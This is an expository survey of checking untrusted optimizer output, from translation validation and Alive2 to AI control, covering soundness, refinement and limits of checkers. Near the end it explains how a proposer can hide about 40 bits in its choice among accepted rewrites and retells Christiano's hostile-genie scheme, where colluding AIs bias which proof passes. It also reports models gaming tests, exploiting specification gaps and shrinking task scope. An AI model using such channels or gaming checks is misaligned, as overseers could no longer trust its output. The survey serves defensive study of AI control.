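# Untrusted AI Proposals and Trusted Checkers: Evidence from Program Optimization

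## The design: an untrusted proposer, a trusted checker and a fallback

Program optimization means rewriting a program to run faster or take up less space without changing what it does. Most of this work happens inside compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler first turns the source code into an intermediate representation (IR), a simpler language used during optimization. It then runs a series of passes over the IR, each designed to make one kind of improvement, and finally emits machine code. The best-known IR belongs to LLVM, a compiler framework used for C, Rust, Swift and other languages.

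Programmers choose how much to optimize by setting a level. In GCC, the other large open-source compiler, the default is -O0, which compiles fastest and produces unoptimized code, according to GCC's *Optimization Levels*. Levels -O1 and -O2 turn on progressively more passes. A listing of GCC's options at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows that -O3 adds passes including function inlining (copying a function's body to the place that calls it) and loop vectorization (handling several array elements with one instruction). Experiments also use these levels as baselines. -O3 is much harder to beat than -O0 because it requires improving on nearly everything the compiler's own passes can do.

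An ordinary compiler applies transformations that its developers wrote in advance. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest code that computes a given function. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) described the first one. Its main example was the sign function, which returns 1, 0 or −1 for positive, zero and negative numbers. A C compiler produced nine instructions for this function. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no conditional jumps by manipulating the processor's carry flag. Code like this is hard to read, and anyone who uses it needs a way to check that it is correct.

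### The loop

The design splits the work between two programs. An untrusted *proposer* suggests changes, and a trusted *checker* accepts or rejects each one. A round goes like this:

1. Take a piece of the original code, f.
2. Ask the proposer for a rewrite, f′.
3. Give both to the checker, with a time limit.
4. If the checker accepts, put f′ in the place of f.
5. If the checker rejects f′, crashes or runs out of time, keep f.

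Step 5 is the fallback. The proposer may be a random search, a buggy compiler pass or a language model.

The checker usually has to establish that f and f′ are equivalent, meaning that they give the same result on every allowed input. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an incorrect rewrite, and *complete* if it accepts every correct one. Soundness alone is enough for safety, because after a round the program contains either f or an f′ that a sound checker has accepted. This holds regardless of how the proposer works. It also holds over multiple rounds, since if f′ is equivalent to f and f″ to f′, then f″ is equivalent to f.

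A false acceptance is therefore much worse than a false rejection, because it puts a bug into the program, while a false rejection only loses the speed a good rewrite would have added. A checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless, because the program would never get faster.

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, built a simple version of the loop for Scratch, a visual programming language. Their optimizer is "free to be large, heuristic, and wrong". It sends a short certificate with each rewrite, stating what kind of edit it made and where. The checker treats the certificate as a set of hints. It parses both programs again, recomputes every condition that kind of edit depends on, and confirms that the programs differ only by the declared edit. The checker is fail-closed, which means that any outcome other than an explicit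 acceptance is a rejection, including an error in the checker itself.

Other systems change the last step. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) sends the checker's diagnostics back to a language model, which tries again. *Peregrine* (Rhee, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which checks compilers for network devices, discards a failed output and returns an error. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fallback can be part of the finished program. Suppose the proposer has a fast version g that is correct only for inputs with some property P, such as lists that are already sorted. The new program tests P on each call, runs g if P holds and runs f otherwise. It gives the same result as f on every input, but testing P adds work to each call.

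The design still requires trust in the checker, the specification of what counts as correct, the compiler that built the checker, and the hardware. These make up the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. The proposer is outside this base, so it can be enlarged or replaced with a stronger model without adding anything that people have to trust.

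### A multiplication and a shift

A tiny rewrite shows how much the checker has to verify. Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, just as appending a zero to a decimal number multiplies it by ten. For example, 101 (5) becomes 1010 (10). Shifts have traditionally been faster than multiplications, so compilers make the swap, and one of LLVM's tests checks that the optimizer turns a multiplication by 2 into a shift by 1. For 32-bit integers, the two are equivalent on all 4,294,967,296 inputs. If the result is too big to fit, both operations drop the same top bit.

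The same idea once went wrong for a single constant. An LLVM instruction can carry the flag nsw ("no signed wrap"), which means that its result should fit into the signed range from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. If it doesn't, the result is "poison", a value on which later code cannot rely. LLVM used to rewrite the multiplication of x by −2³¹ as a left shift by 31 places and keep the flag. Majnemer (2014), in *InstCombine*, pointed out that this fails when x = 1. The product, −2³¹, fits, but the shift moves the 1 into the sign position, which counts as overflow, so the rewrite made a valid program compute poison. The fix was to drop the flag.

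More than ten years later, *Drop NSW when converting shl X, BW - 1 back into mul* (Zheng, 2025) fixed the reverse error, in the code that turns the shift back into a multiplication. That code was wrong for x = −1, where the shift gives −2³¹ without overflow but the product, 2³¹, is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. Zheng attached a check by Alive2, an automatic checker for LLVM IR.

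Experienced engineers wrote the rule behind the 2014 bug without help from a language model, and the rule is correct for nearly every constant and input. The example also shows why requiring equivalence is sometimes too strict. When the original result is already poison, a rewrite can return any value without harming a valid program. Checkers for languages with poison values therefore test for *refinement*, meaning that the replacement shows only behaviour that the original permitted.

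### Trusting, testing or proving the optimizer

Most software depends on trust in the optimizer. Production compilers deserve much of that trust, but they do contain bugs. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, a set of slides from 2015, reports that the random testing tool Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. The slides also describe an older GCC bug that removed valid pointer comparisons, and with them some programs' bounds checks, creating a security hole. Trust in production compilers comes from years of use by many people, and a rewrite that a model has just produced has no such record.

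Testing the output is a faster alternative, but it leaves most inputs unchecked, as Massalin's program shows. The first version compared candidates exactly, as logical formulas. It checked about 40 programs a second and reached lengths of three instructions. Running each candidate on a few inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second and the length to about twelve instructions. For the sign function, the test inputs were the numbers from −1024 to 1024, roughly one in two million of the possible inputs. Massalin then dropped the exact check, inspected the programs that passed the tests by hand, and had found no wrong ones.

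That record depended on where the candidates came from. A model rewarded for passing the tests tends to produce programs that pass them and fail elsewhere, while an enumeration of all short programs has no such tendency. Ye and colleagues collect cases, including an apparent sixfold speedup that came from regenerating test values instead of storing them, and an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimization system had accepted. Tests are still useful for filtering candidates before they reach a checker, but tests alone are least reliable when the proposer is strongest.

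The remaining alternative is to prove the optimizer correct once, so that no output needs checking. Researchers have done this for whole compilers. But every change to a proved optimizer requires new proof work, which tends to freeze the compiler's design, as Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman pointed out in *Translation Validation* in 1998. *Some Goals for High-impact Verified Compiler Research*, an essay on compiler researcher John Regehr's blog, lists the obstacles for GCC and LLVM: hundreds of entangled transformations, an unsafe implementation language and constant development. It concludes that such a proof "is never going to happen". A large neural network does not even have a readable algorithm from which to start a proof.

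Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, compared the effort of checking each output with that of proving the optimizer itself correct. Under Rinard's supervision, the coding agent Claude Code wrote three standard optimizations both ways. For the removal of unreachable code, the checked version took 18 minutes of active time and no new proofs, while the proved version took almost six hours and 4,348 new lines of theorems and proofs. Across the three optimizations, the proved versions took between 7.6 and 19.9 times as much active time. The ratio falls to about four if the time for the checked versions includes improvements to the shared checker, which was itself proved correct. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, since they come from three simple optimizations, one agent and one supervisor, though Rinard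 expects the gap to widen for harder optimizations.

The agent also chose slower algorithms when it had to prove them correct, and it repeatedly tried to reduce the scope of the task. In Rinard's timings, on the benchmark that took longest to compile, a proved version of constant propagation (computing known values in advance) took almost ten times as long as the unproved version, its certificate and the check combined. On a small dot-product benchmark, the checked version took nearly three times as long as the proved one, with almost all of that time spent in the checker. Both slowdowns affect compile time but not the speed of the finished program.

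### Where the idea comes from

The pattern is about thirty years old. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described proof-carrying code, a way for an operating system to run code from untrusted sources. The supplier must attach a formal proof that the code obeys the system's published safety policy. Necula and Lee tested the method on network packet filters written in hand-tuned assembly language. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further safety checks and were faster than filters built with the usual techniques. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) extended the method and explained why tampering is harmless. Most changes to the code or the proof make validation fail, and if validation still succeeds, the changed code is safe too.

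Proof-carrying code established safety, a weaker property than equivalence. Pnueli and colleagues extended the approach to compilers with translation validation, in which a separate tool compares each output of a compiler with its input. Their tool produced either a proof script, for a very small proof checker to confirm, or a counterexample showing how the two programs differ. A year later, *Credible Compilers* (Rinard, 1999) proposed that the compiler itself generate a proof for each run.

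Rinard and Marinov, in *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, worked this out for low-level code in the same year. They predicted that developers would ship buggier compilers sooner, because a wrong transformation would be caught and discarded at once, and that anyone could contribute a component: "There is no need to trust anyone." Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, then showed that the approach worked on a real compiler, GCC. The validator took about as much effort to build as one compiler pass and handled programs as large as the Linux kernel. It slowed compilation by a factor of four, and for some optimizations it raised a false alarm in about 10% of functions.

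### Language models as proposers

Rinard and Marinov had human contributors in mind. Language models fit their description better than human teams do, since they produce many rewrites and some are wrong. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies of language models in compilation and calls the models "powerful, but not perfectly reliable". In some of these systems, the model only selects from a list of valid compiler options. This is safe without a checker, but the model can't find an optimization that isn't on the list. In others, the model rewrites the code itself. It can then find optimizations that no list includes, but it can also produce incorrect code, so a checker is worth having.

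Models can now also supply the evidence. Writing formal proofs by hand was so laborious that few people did it outside critical software. Ye and colleagues note that agents now write long machine-checked proofs, including a complete one of Fermat's Last Theorem. They ask the agent for a faster function and a proof that it equals the old one. The old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

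Checking can limit performance by excluding good rewrites. The checker rejects some because it cannot decide whether they are correct. Others are never proposed, because a proposer that must also write the proof may choose a less ambitious change that it can prove. Singh and colleagues observed no incorrect rewrites in their system, but most of their benchmarks ran slower than with the hand-written optimizer from which the model had learned. The proposer and the checker may each contribute to such a gap, and measuring their separate effects takes careful experiments.

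The other open question is which domains allow a checker at all. A checker requires the original program to have an exact meaning, and it requires an agreed definition of "the same". Equivalence is decidable in Rhee and colleagues' setting because many packet-processing languages lack unbounded loops. Si and Zhang first had to specify an observer, because deleting a comment from a Scratch project changes what someone editing the project sees but not what someone playing the game sees. Ye and colleagues leave out functions that read files or call foreign code because Lean, the language of their proofs, does not define what those operations do.

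## What theory says a checker guarantees and what it must reject

### The guarantee

The argument that the loop is safe uses a relation R between programs, where R(P, Q) means that Q is an acceptable replacement for P. R can be equivalence or refinement, for example. A checker is sound for R if R(P, Q) holds whenever the checker accepts a rewrite from P to Q.

If the loop starts with a program P₀ and runs n times, each round either replaces the program with a version the checker accepted or, through the fallback, keeps it unchanged. Every program is an acceptable replacement for itself, so R holds between each version and the next. If R is also transitive, meaning that R(P, Q) and R(Q, S) together imply R(P, S), then R(P₀, Pₙ) holds for the final program Pₙ. As before, this guarantee does not depend on the proposer's aims or skill. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the same point about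 proofs that AI systems would supply for their actions in the world.

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. It states the one-round version as a theorem: an unproved optimizer gives the same formal guarantee as a proved one if a proved checker examines each output and the source code stays unchanged when the check fails. CompCert now pairs some unproved optimizations with proved checkers. Tristan and Leroy proved the checkers for two of them, including instruction scheduling, as *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) recounts.

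### When the relation composes

The strictest relation Leroy considers requires both programs to have the same set of observable behaviours. This is too strict for C, which lets the compiler choose the evaluation order of many expressions. Refinement allows that choice but still forbids some useful changes. For example, it forbids deleting a division by zero whose result is never used, because the deletion removes a crash. Leroy therefore requires refinement only when the original program cannot go wrong.

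That weaker relation still composes. If P₀ cannot go wrong, every behaviour of P₁ is also a behaviour of P₀. P₁ therefore cannot go wrong either, which is the condition for the next step.

Approximate equality does not compose. If a checker accepts any rewrite whose numerical result is within 0.001 of the previous version's, the result may be off by as much as 0.1 after a hundred rewrites. The checker can prevent this by comparing every new version with P₀ instead of with its predecessor, or by setting a fixed limit on total error across the whole chain.

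Chains can also mix relations, for instance when a program passes through several languages. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) derives the rule that such a chain is only as trustworthy as its weakest step and preserves only the observations that every step preserves. If one translation preserves both the register contents and the exit code, and the next preserves only the exit code, the chain guarantees only the exit code. Language models wrote most of that paper and all of its code, and no human reviewed either for semantic correctness, but the proof assistant Lean has checked the core of the composition rules.

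A checker must also compare the right pair of programs. In Si and Zhang's Scratch optimizer, the checker tests each step against the program that the previous step produced, because a certificate covers only one step. This matters in practice because on 57 of 300 projects, the accepted result combined two or more kinds of edit, in sequences of up to seven steps.

### Why some correct rewrites must be lost

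Soundness alone is easy to achieve, but no general-purpose analysis can be both sound and complete for a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) notes this limit, citing a theorem that Rice published in 1953.

No checker can correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent in every case, because no program can decide, for every program M, whether M ever stops (the halting problem). For any M, we can write two functions of a whole number n. The function f always returns 0. The function f′ runs M for n steps, then returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If M never stops, f′ also always returns 0, so the two functions are equivalent. If M stops after 5,000 steps, they differ at n = 5,000. A checker that gave the right verdict on every such pair would therefore solve the halting problem.

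Both functions finish on every input, so the difficulty does not come from code that might hang. *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory* (2013) proves that equality remains undecidable even if only fast programs are allowed, meaning those whose running time grows at most with the square of the input's length.

Wrong rewrites are easier to catch than correct ones are to confirm. Testing f and f′ on n = 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually expose any difference between them, but no finite number of tests would show that they always agree. For programs that may run forever, wrong rewrites may no longer be easier to catch. *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects* (2012) examines lambda terms, the notation on which functional programming languages build. For their observable behaviour, no proof system can establish every true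 equality, and none can establish every true inequality.

The limit does not apply when inputs and memory are bounded. A computer can try all of the roughly four billion inputs of a function that takes one 32-bit number. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so equivalence between two such functions is decidable in principle, but there are far too many inputs to test them all. False rejections in this case come from the checker's time limit. Leroy also notes that a checker can be complete for one family of transformations, which is enough if the proposer uses only that family.

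The number of correct rewrites a checker rejects has to be measured experimentally, because the theorem does not give it. Developers can usually extend a checker to accept a particular correct rewrite that it rejected. Rinard's coding agent did this several times, after the checker rejected correct certificates because it could not simplify certain expressions. But however many times a checker is extended, it will still reject some correct rewrites.

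### What certificates change

With a certificate, the proposer does the searching and the checker only confirms what the proposer found. For example, a loop might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a proposed rewrite might return n(n + 1)/2 directly. Without a certificate, the checker would have to discover why the two agree. A certificate can state that after k rounds the running total is k(k + 1)/2. The checker then confirms that this is true for k = 0, and that adding k + 1 to k(k + 1)/2 gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. Both checks together take a few lines of algebra, however large n is.

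Certificates range from a few hints to a complete formal proof. When the certificate is a complete proof, checking the optimization just means checking the proof, and the checker needs no special knowledge of compilers.

Kirsch points out that rejecting a rewrite and accepting one need different kinds of evidence. A single input on which the original and rewritten programs differ is enough to show that the rewrite is wrong, and anyone can confirm the difference by running both. Showing that a rewrite is correct requires an argument about all inputs, so certificates matter most for acceptance.

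Even with certificates, any sound checker leaves some correct rewrites without a certificate that it accepts. Suppose instead that every correct rewrite had one. A program could then generate all possible certificates, shortest first, and check each one against the pair f and f′ from the halting argument. If M never stops, the search would eventually find a certificate that the checker accepts. If M does stop, running M at the same time would reveal it. Together, the search and the run would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

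*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit for policies that AI systems have to follow. It measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some complexity threshold. The paper recommends shifting to proof-based verification. Proofs make individual cases much easier to check, but any fixed proof system still fails to certify some compliant ones.

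Certificates also create a new way to fail, because a proposer may find a correct rewrite but run out of time before it can prove it. Ye and colleagues observe that the failed attempt does not show whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is unfinished, so the proposer has to guess whether to keep working on the proof or try different code.

### Four sources of lost performance

A checked optimizer may produce slower programs than an ideal one for four reasons:

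- The proposer suggests wrong rewrites. The checker is right to reject them, and the speed they seemed to offer was never available.
- The checker rejects correct rewrites, because it cannot decide them or runs out of time.
- The checkable language cannot express some good rewrites, so they never reach the checker. Ye and colleagues require a replacement function to have the same input and output types as the original. A better data format that several functions share would need a more general relation than equality.
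- Checking itself takes time, either before the program runs or while it runs.

Suppose a program calls ten functions that take 10 ms each, 100 ms in total. The proposer finds correct rewrites that double the speed of eight of them, and its proposals for the other two are wrong. With all eight rewrites, the program would take 8 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 60 ms. But the checker accepts only five of the eight correct rewrites, so the program takes 5 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 75 ms.

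| Version of the program | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 ms | 1.00 |
| All eight correct rewrites | 60 ms | 1.67 |
| The five that the checker accepts | 75 ms | 1.33 |
| The same five, each with a 1 ms test at run time | 80 ms | 1.25 |

False rejections cause the 15 ms difference between the second and third rows. If the remaining two functions also have correct rewrites that double their speed, a better proposer could have saved another 10 ms, but no change to the checker could have saved that time. The last row applies to rewrites that are correct only for some inputs and must test for those inputs on each call.

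A check before the program runs can take longer than the optimization. When Rinard measured this for constant propagation on 24 benchmarks, checking the certificate took 8 to 63 times as long as transforming the code and writing the certificate combined. Rinard suggests combining several simple optimizations so they share one check. Whether the checking time matters depends on how often the program runs. If the check takes an hour and the optimization saves 25 ms per run, the program must run 144,000 times to make up that hour.

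The share of rewrites that a checker accepts is a poor measure of how much speedup its rejections prevent. Suppose that, in the example, one function instead takes 91 ms and the other nine take 1 ms each, and that correct rewrites would double the speed of the slow function and seven of the fast ones. A checker that rejects only the slow function's rewrite accepts seven of the eight, but the program becomes only 1.04 times as fast. With all eight, it would become 1.96 times as fast.

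Wrong proposals are also hard to tell from false rejections, because both appear in the logs as rewrites the checker did not accept. To separate them, someone has to examine the rejected rewrites with a stronger method or find inputs on which they fail.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A sound checker guarantees only R. CompCert's proof covers a program's exchanges with the outside world and whether the program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. It does not cover running time, so a replacement that took a thousand times as long would satisfy the same theorem. The proof also treats memory as infinite.

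Secrets can leak for the same reason. Suppose a program compares a password with a stored one by looking at every character before answering. An optimizer could make it stop at the first mismatch, which is faster and gives the same answer, but the time it takes then reveals how many leading characters were right. A checker that compares only results would accept this change.

Developers can add such a property to R, but doing so requires a new theory. *Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (Malarchick, 2026) does this for quantum programs that take measurements partway through and use the outcomes to choose later operations. In one example, moving a measurement out of a branch leaves the program's results unchanged but raises its modelled running time from 1,532 to 1,690 nanoseconds. The delay occurs because an enclosing branch depends on the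 same classical bit, so an operation inside it must wait for the new measurement. The paper gives conditions under which such moves never cause a delay and proves in Lean that these conditions suffice for any sequence of moves at any position in the program.

That proof is about a model of the hardware. In a second model, where the controller decides one branch at a time, moving a whole branch can cause a delay, so the theorem for that model covers only moves of single operations. Timing runs on an IBM quantum computer were too noisy to confirm or refute the model's ranking of the programs.

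Most optimizers for ordinary programs measure speed instead of proving it, so they share the weaknesses of testing. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs. On average, one program in a pair appeared to be 1.12 times as fast as the other, and in the top 5% of pairs the apparent speedup reached 1.91. An optimizer that trusted single measurements would therefore accept many rewrites that don't make the program faster.

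The specification can be wrong too. If the old code serves as the specification, the new code inherits its bugs. A separately written specification may leave out behaviour that users need. In Leroy's example, a program has to print a prime number. A version that prints 11 instead of 7 meets the specification, although anyone who relied on the 7 will notice the change. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit such gaps by dropping behaviour that the specification doesn't mention.

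The guarantee depends on the soundness of the actual checker, and audits have found checkers that accepted wrong rewrites. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode* describes a project that checked the compiled code of seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. The project used SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula over numbers and bit strings can be satisfied, and one of them returned an unsound model during the experiments. Even a perfect checker relies on a formal description of the language, and Kirsch lists the match between that description and the real language as an assumption that testing can support but not prove.

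### The choice among correct answers

Several rewrites of the same code may all be correct, and the proposer can influence which one ends up in the program. Suppose the checker would accept any of four variants at each of 20 places. The proposer can then choose among 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ programs, about a trillion. Its choice carries 40 bits of information, enough to encode five characters of text. The checker would accept any of these programs because they all satisfy R.

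This counting argument only puts an upper limit on the proposer's remaining freedom. It doesn't show that a proposer could use that freedom to do harm. How much the 40 bits matter depends on what R leaves out, because the variants may differ in timing or memory use but not in anything R covers.

The trusted side can reduce the number of bits by choosing with a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest accepted variant and breaking ties alphabetically. If it sees all four variants at each place, the rule determines the program completely and no bits remain. But the proposer may withhold variants. Even if the rule permits only one variant at each place, the proposer can still decide whether to submit it, which leaves one bit per place, or 20 bits in all. In Si and Zhang's system, the untrusted optimizer itself chooses among the accepted versions, though it cannot get an incorrect program accepted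 this way.

### Christiano's hostile genie

The concern that an answer can pass a checker and still do harm is older than language models. In the LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) imagined a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilization. It sits in a bottle and can communicate only through an automatic filter. The owner wants an answer that a machine can check, such as a proof of a theorem. Christiano argued that letting every valid proof through would be dangerous, because the genie could pick one that also contained an encoded threat.

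Christiano's filter reveals only whether the genie supplied a valid proof. It always responds after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't use the timing to send a message. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks further genies for a proof of that length that begins with 0 or with 1, and finds each later bit the same way. This produces the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of that length, without letting any genie choose it.

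This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also sketched a version that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. It uses roughly 40 yes-or-no questions to find the length by repeated halving, and another 40 or so to find how many random conditions, each met by about half of all proofs, leave only one proof. The filter can then let the whole proof through, since the genie has no other proof to choose.

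A genie cannot fake success, because the filter checks its proof. It can only pretend to have failed. To prevent this, the owner frees every genie that succeeds and destroys every one that fails. This assumes that genies care more about their own release than anything else.

One commenter argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a secure filter was impossible. Others replied that this confuses finding proofs with checking them, since some statements have no proof but checking a given proof is a simple mechanical task. The commenter jimrandomh explained that the scheme was meant to prevent a correct answer with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", rather than a false answer.

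The more serious objections concerned the genies' incentives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied that genies in separate bottles could cooperate without contact by predicting one another's reasoning. Some would then sacrifice themselves by withholding proofs until the remaining answer served them all. Christiano answered that a genie gains nothing from a plan that ends in its own destruction. Jimrandomh agreed that this followed from the assumptions but thought a real system was unlikely to satisfy them, since a genie that took over the universe might undo its punishment. Vladimir Nesov asked why anyone who could motivate a genie so reliably would not ask it for the shortest proof.

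About two years later, the commenter Wei Dai raised the further possibility that genies might commit to cooperating before they know whether they will lose by it. Christiano conceded the point and added a note to the post saying, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

The concession concerned the attempt to control which proof the genies would supply. A proof that passes a sound filter is still valid, even if the genies colluded. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, had suggested asking only questions with a unique answer, so that the genies would have no choice about what to supply. Questions in program optimization rarely have a unique answer, because most functions have many correct fast versions.

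## How checkers decide whether a rewrite is correct

A checker can search for an input on which the rewrite fails, compare the two programs using a procedure proved sound, or check a proof supplied by the optimizer. Developers can also avoid checking individual rewrites by restricting the optimizer to combinations of transformations they have already proved correct. Every method requires an exact definition of correctness, even for code as simple as a comparison of two small integers.

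### The same rewrite, right and wrong

Suppose a proposer replaces the test a − b > a + b with b < 0. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, because subtracting a from both sides leaves −b > b, which holds exactly when b is negative. The rewrite saves an addition and a subtraction.

Integers in a processor have a fixed width. A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, and wraparound arithmetic adds or subtracts 256 to bring a result outside that range back into it. If a = b = 100, then a − b is 0 and a + b is 200, which wraps to −56. The original test, a − b > a + b, is then true because 0 > −56, but its replacement, b < 0, is false, so the rewrite is wrong.

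The rewrite is also wrong on many other inputs. The two sides of the test differ by 2b, which is at most 256 in size. At most one side overflows for any pair of inputs, and the overflow moves that side by 256, which is always enough to reverse the outcome. The rewrite therefore fails on exactly the pairs where an operation overflows, which is 32,768 of the 65,536 pairs, or half.

C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a C compiler can give both operations LLVM's nsw flag, which turns an overflowing result into poison. For a = b = 100, the original test then evaluates to poison, so a replacement may return any value. With the flags, the rewrite is correct for every input. Java requires signed overflow to wrap around, so a Java compiler must not make the same change.

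### Refinement and undefined behaviour

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) explains that LLVM has two kinds of undefined behaviour. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, allows the program to do anything. Deferred undefined behaviour, such as poison, does no harm until the program uses the value in certain ways. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, and branching on it is immediate undefined behaviour. The deferred kind exists to allow faster code, for example by letting the compiler move an addition out of a loop before it knows whether the program will need the result.

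Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, spell out refinement in three cases. For every input:

- If the original triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the replacement may do anything.
- If the original returns poison, the replacement may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the original returns an ordinary value, the replacement must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

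Unlike equivalence, refinement can hold in only one direction. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, compare a function that divides x by y with one that does the same but returns 8888 when y is zero. The second may replace the first, since division by zero is undefined in the first, but the reverse is not allowed because a caller could rely on the 8888. In the overflow example, b < 0 may replace the test with nsw flags, but the reverse change would turn a result of false into poison at a = b = 100.

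LLVM also has undef, an unspecified value that can differ each time the program reads it. If x is undef, the two reads in x + x may give different numbers and an odd sum, so a compiler must not replace 2 × x with x + x. Developers often forget this. When Lopes and colleagues ran their checker on LLVM's unit tests, 43 of the 121 reported violations involved undef. LLVM has since deprecated undef, according to Liao and colleagues.

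Nobody had settled what some parts of the language meant. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible rules for how poison interacts with select, an instruction that picks one of two values, and different parts of LLVM relied on different rules. As a result, LLVM had miscompiled programs in actual use. The LLVM developers had to agree on a rule before a checker could show which parts were wrong.

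### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

Alive2 takes two functions in LLVM IR and translates both into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. For the overflow example with nsw flags, it works roughly like this:

1. Treat a and b as unknown 8-bit numbers, each of which may also be poison or undef.
2. For each result, write one formula for the value and another for whether it is poison. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, which describes Alive2's predecessor Alive, gives the test for addition: add the numbers with one extra bit and see whether the result agrees with the 8-bit sum. For 100 + 100, the 9-bit sum is 200 and the 8-bit sum is −56, so the result is poison.
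3. Write a formula that describes a failure. Its main part is that the original result is not poison and that (a − b > a + b) differs from (b < 0).
4. Ask the solver for values of a and b that satisfy this formula.

With the flags, no such values exist, which proves the rewrite correct for all 8-bit inputs. Without them, the solver can return a = b = 100 or any other failing pair, which developers can check by hand. Alive2 splits step 4 into several smaller queries, on undefined behaviour, poison, undef, the returned value and memory. These are easier to solve and allow more specific error messages.

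The solver translates the arithmetic into circuits that operate on single bits and analyzes those circuits, so it can check a claim about all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers without trying each pair. Undef, which stands for an unspecified value, makes the formula harder to solve. The checker then has to show that for each result the replacement can produce, some choice of the original's unspecified values gives the same result.

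The method finds errors that look harmless to a person. LLVM's vectorizer used to rewrite the sum a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d), which needs fewer instructions, and keep the nsw flags. With the signed 8-bit values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running total stays between 0 and 100, but a + c is 200, which overflows and makes the result poison. The fix was to drop the flags.

Loops are the main gap in what Alive2 proves. It copies the loop body a fixed number of times and leaves out every input that would need more iterations, so it accepts a rewrite that goes wrong only in a later iteration. Copying the body more times helps only up to a point, because larger formulas lead to more timeouts. Vectorization can turn 32 iterations of the original loop into one, so Alive2 needs 64 copies of the original loop body to cover two iterations of the new loop.

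Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen LLVM bugs that other people had reported. It detected 29, and would have accepted the other seven if it had been used to decide which rewrites to allow. One of the seven involved an infinite loop, and one appeared only after about 2¹⁶ loop iterations. Alive2 missed the remaining five because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even when the function has their address.

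Alive2 also needs fixed integer widths. It can prove the overflow rewrite for 8-bit integers and again for 32-bit ones, but not for all widths at once. This matters to someone who wants to add a general rule to a compiler, but rarely when the checker examines a particular program, whose widths are already settled.

Timeouts and unsupported features are a much bigger problem in practice. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the compressor bzip2 and the database SQLite, at -O3 and ran Alive2 on the roughly 24,400 function pairs that the optimizer had changed. It proved 5,364 of them correct, about 22%, and found 84 violations. It timed out on 5,472 and ran out of memory on 462. Another 12,840 used features it didn't support, such as function pointers. A system that accepted only changes proven by that version of Alive2 would have rejected about 78% of them, and most of those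 were probably correct, since they came from a mature optimizer. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

More recently, Liao and colleagues tried Alive2 on 30 correct rewrites that had no loops and used fixed widths. It proved 20 and timed out on the other 10. Such timeouts often come from wide multiplications and divisions, because their circuits are large.

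Some of these figures reflect Alive2's purpose. Its developers built it to find bugs in LLVM and wanted no false alarms, because programmers soon ignore a tool that raises them. When Alive2 has to approximate an unsupported feature and an apparent bug depends on the approximation, it reports no bug. When a check succeeds, it prints "Transformation seems to be correct!" A checker that decides whether to accept a rewrite has to reject any it cannot verify. It also has to refuse rewrites of loops or accept the risk of missing bugs that appear only after more iterations than it checks.

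### Validators that come with a soundness proof

Neither Alive2 nor Z3 has been proved correct, but Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove two checkers sound. Both check the output of an unverified instruction scheduler, which reorders instructions so that the processor can run more of them at the same time.

The checkers use symbolic execution, which means running code on names instead of numbers. Suppose a block of code sets z to x + y and then t to z × y. If x and y start with the unknown values x₀ and y₀, the block ends with z = x₀ + y₀ and t = (x₀ + y₀) × y₀. If the original block and the reordered block end with the same expression for every variable, they compute the same results.

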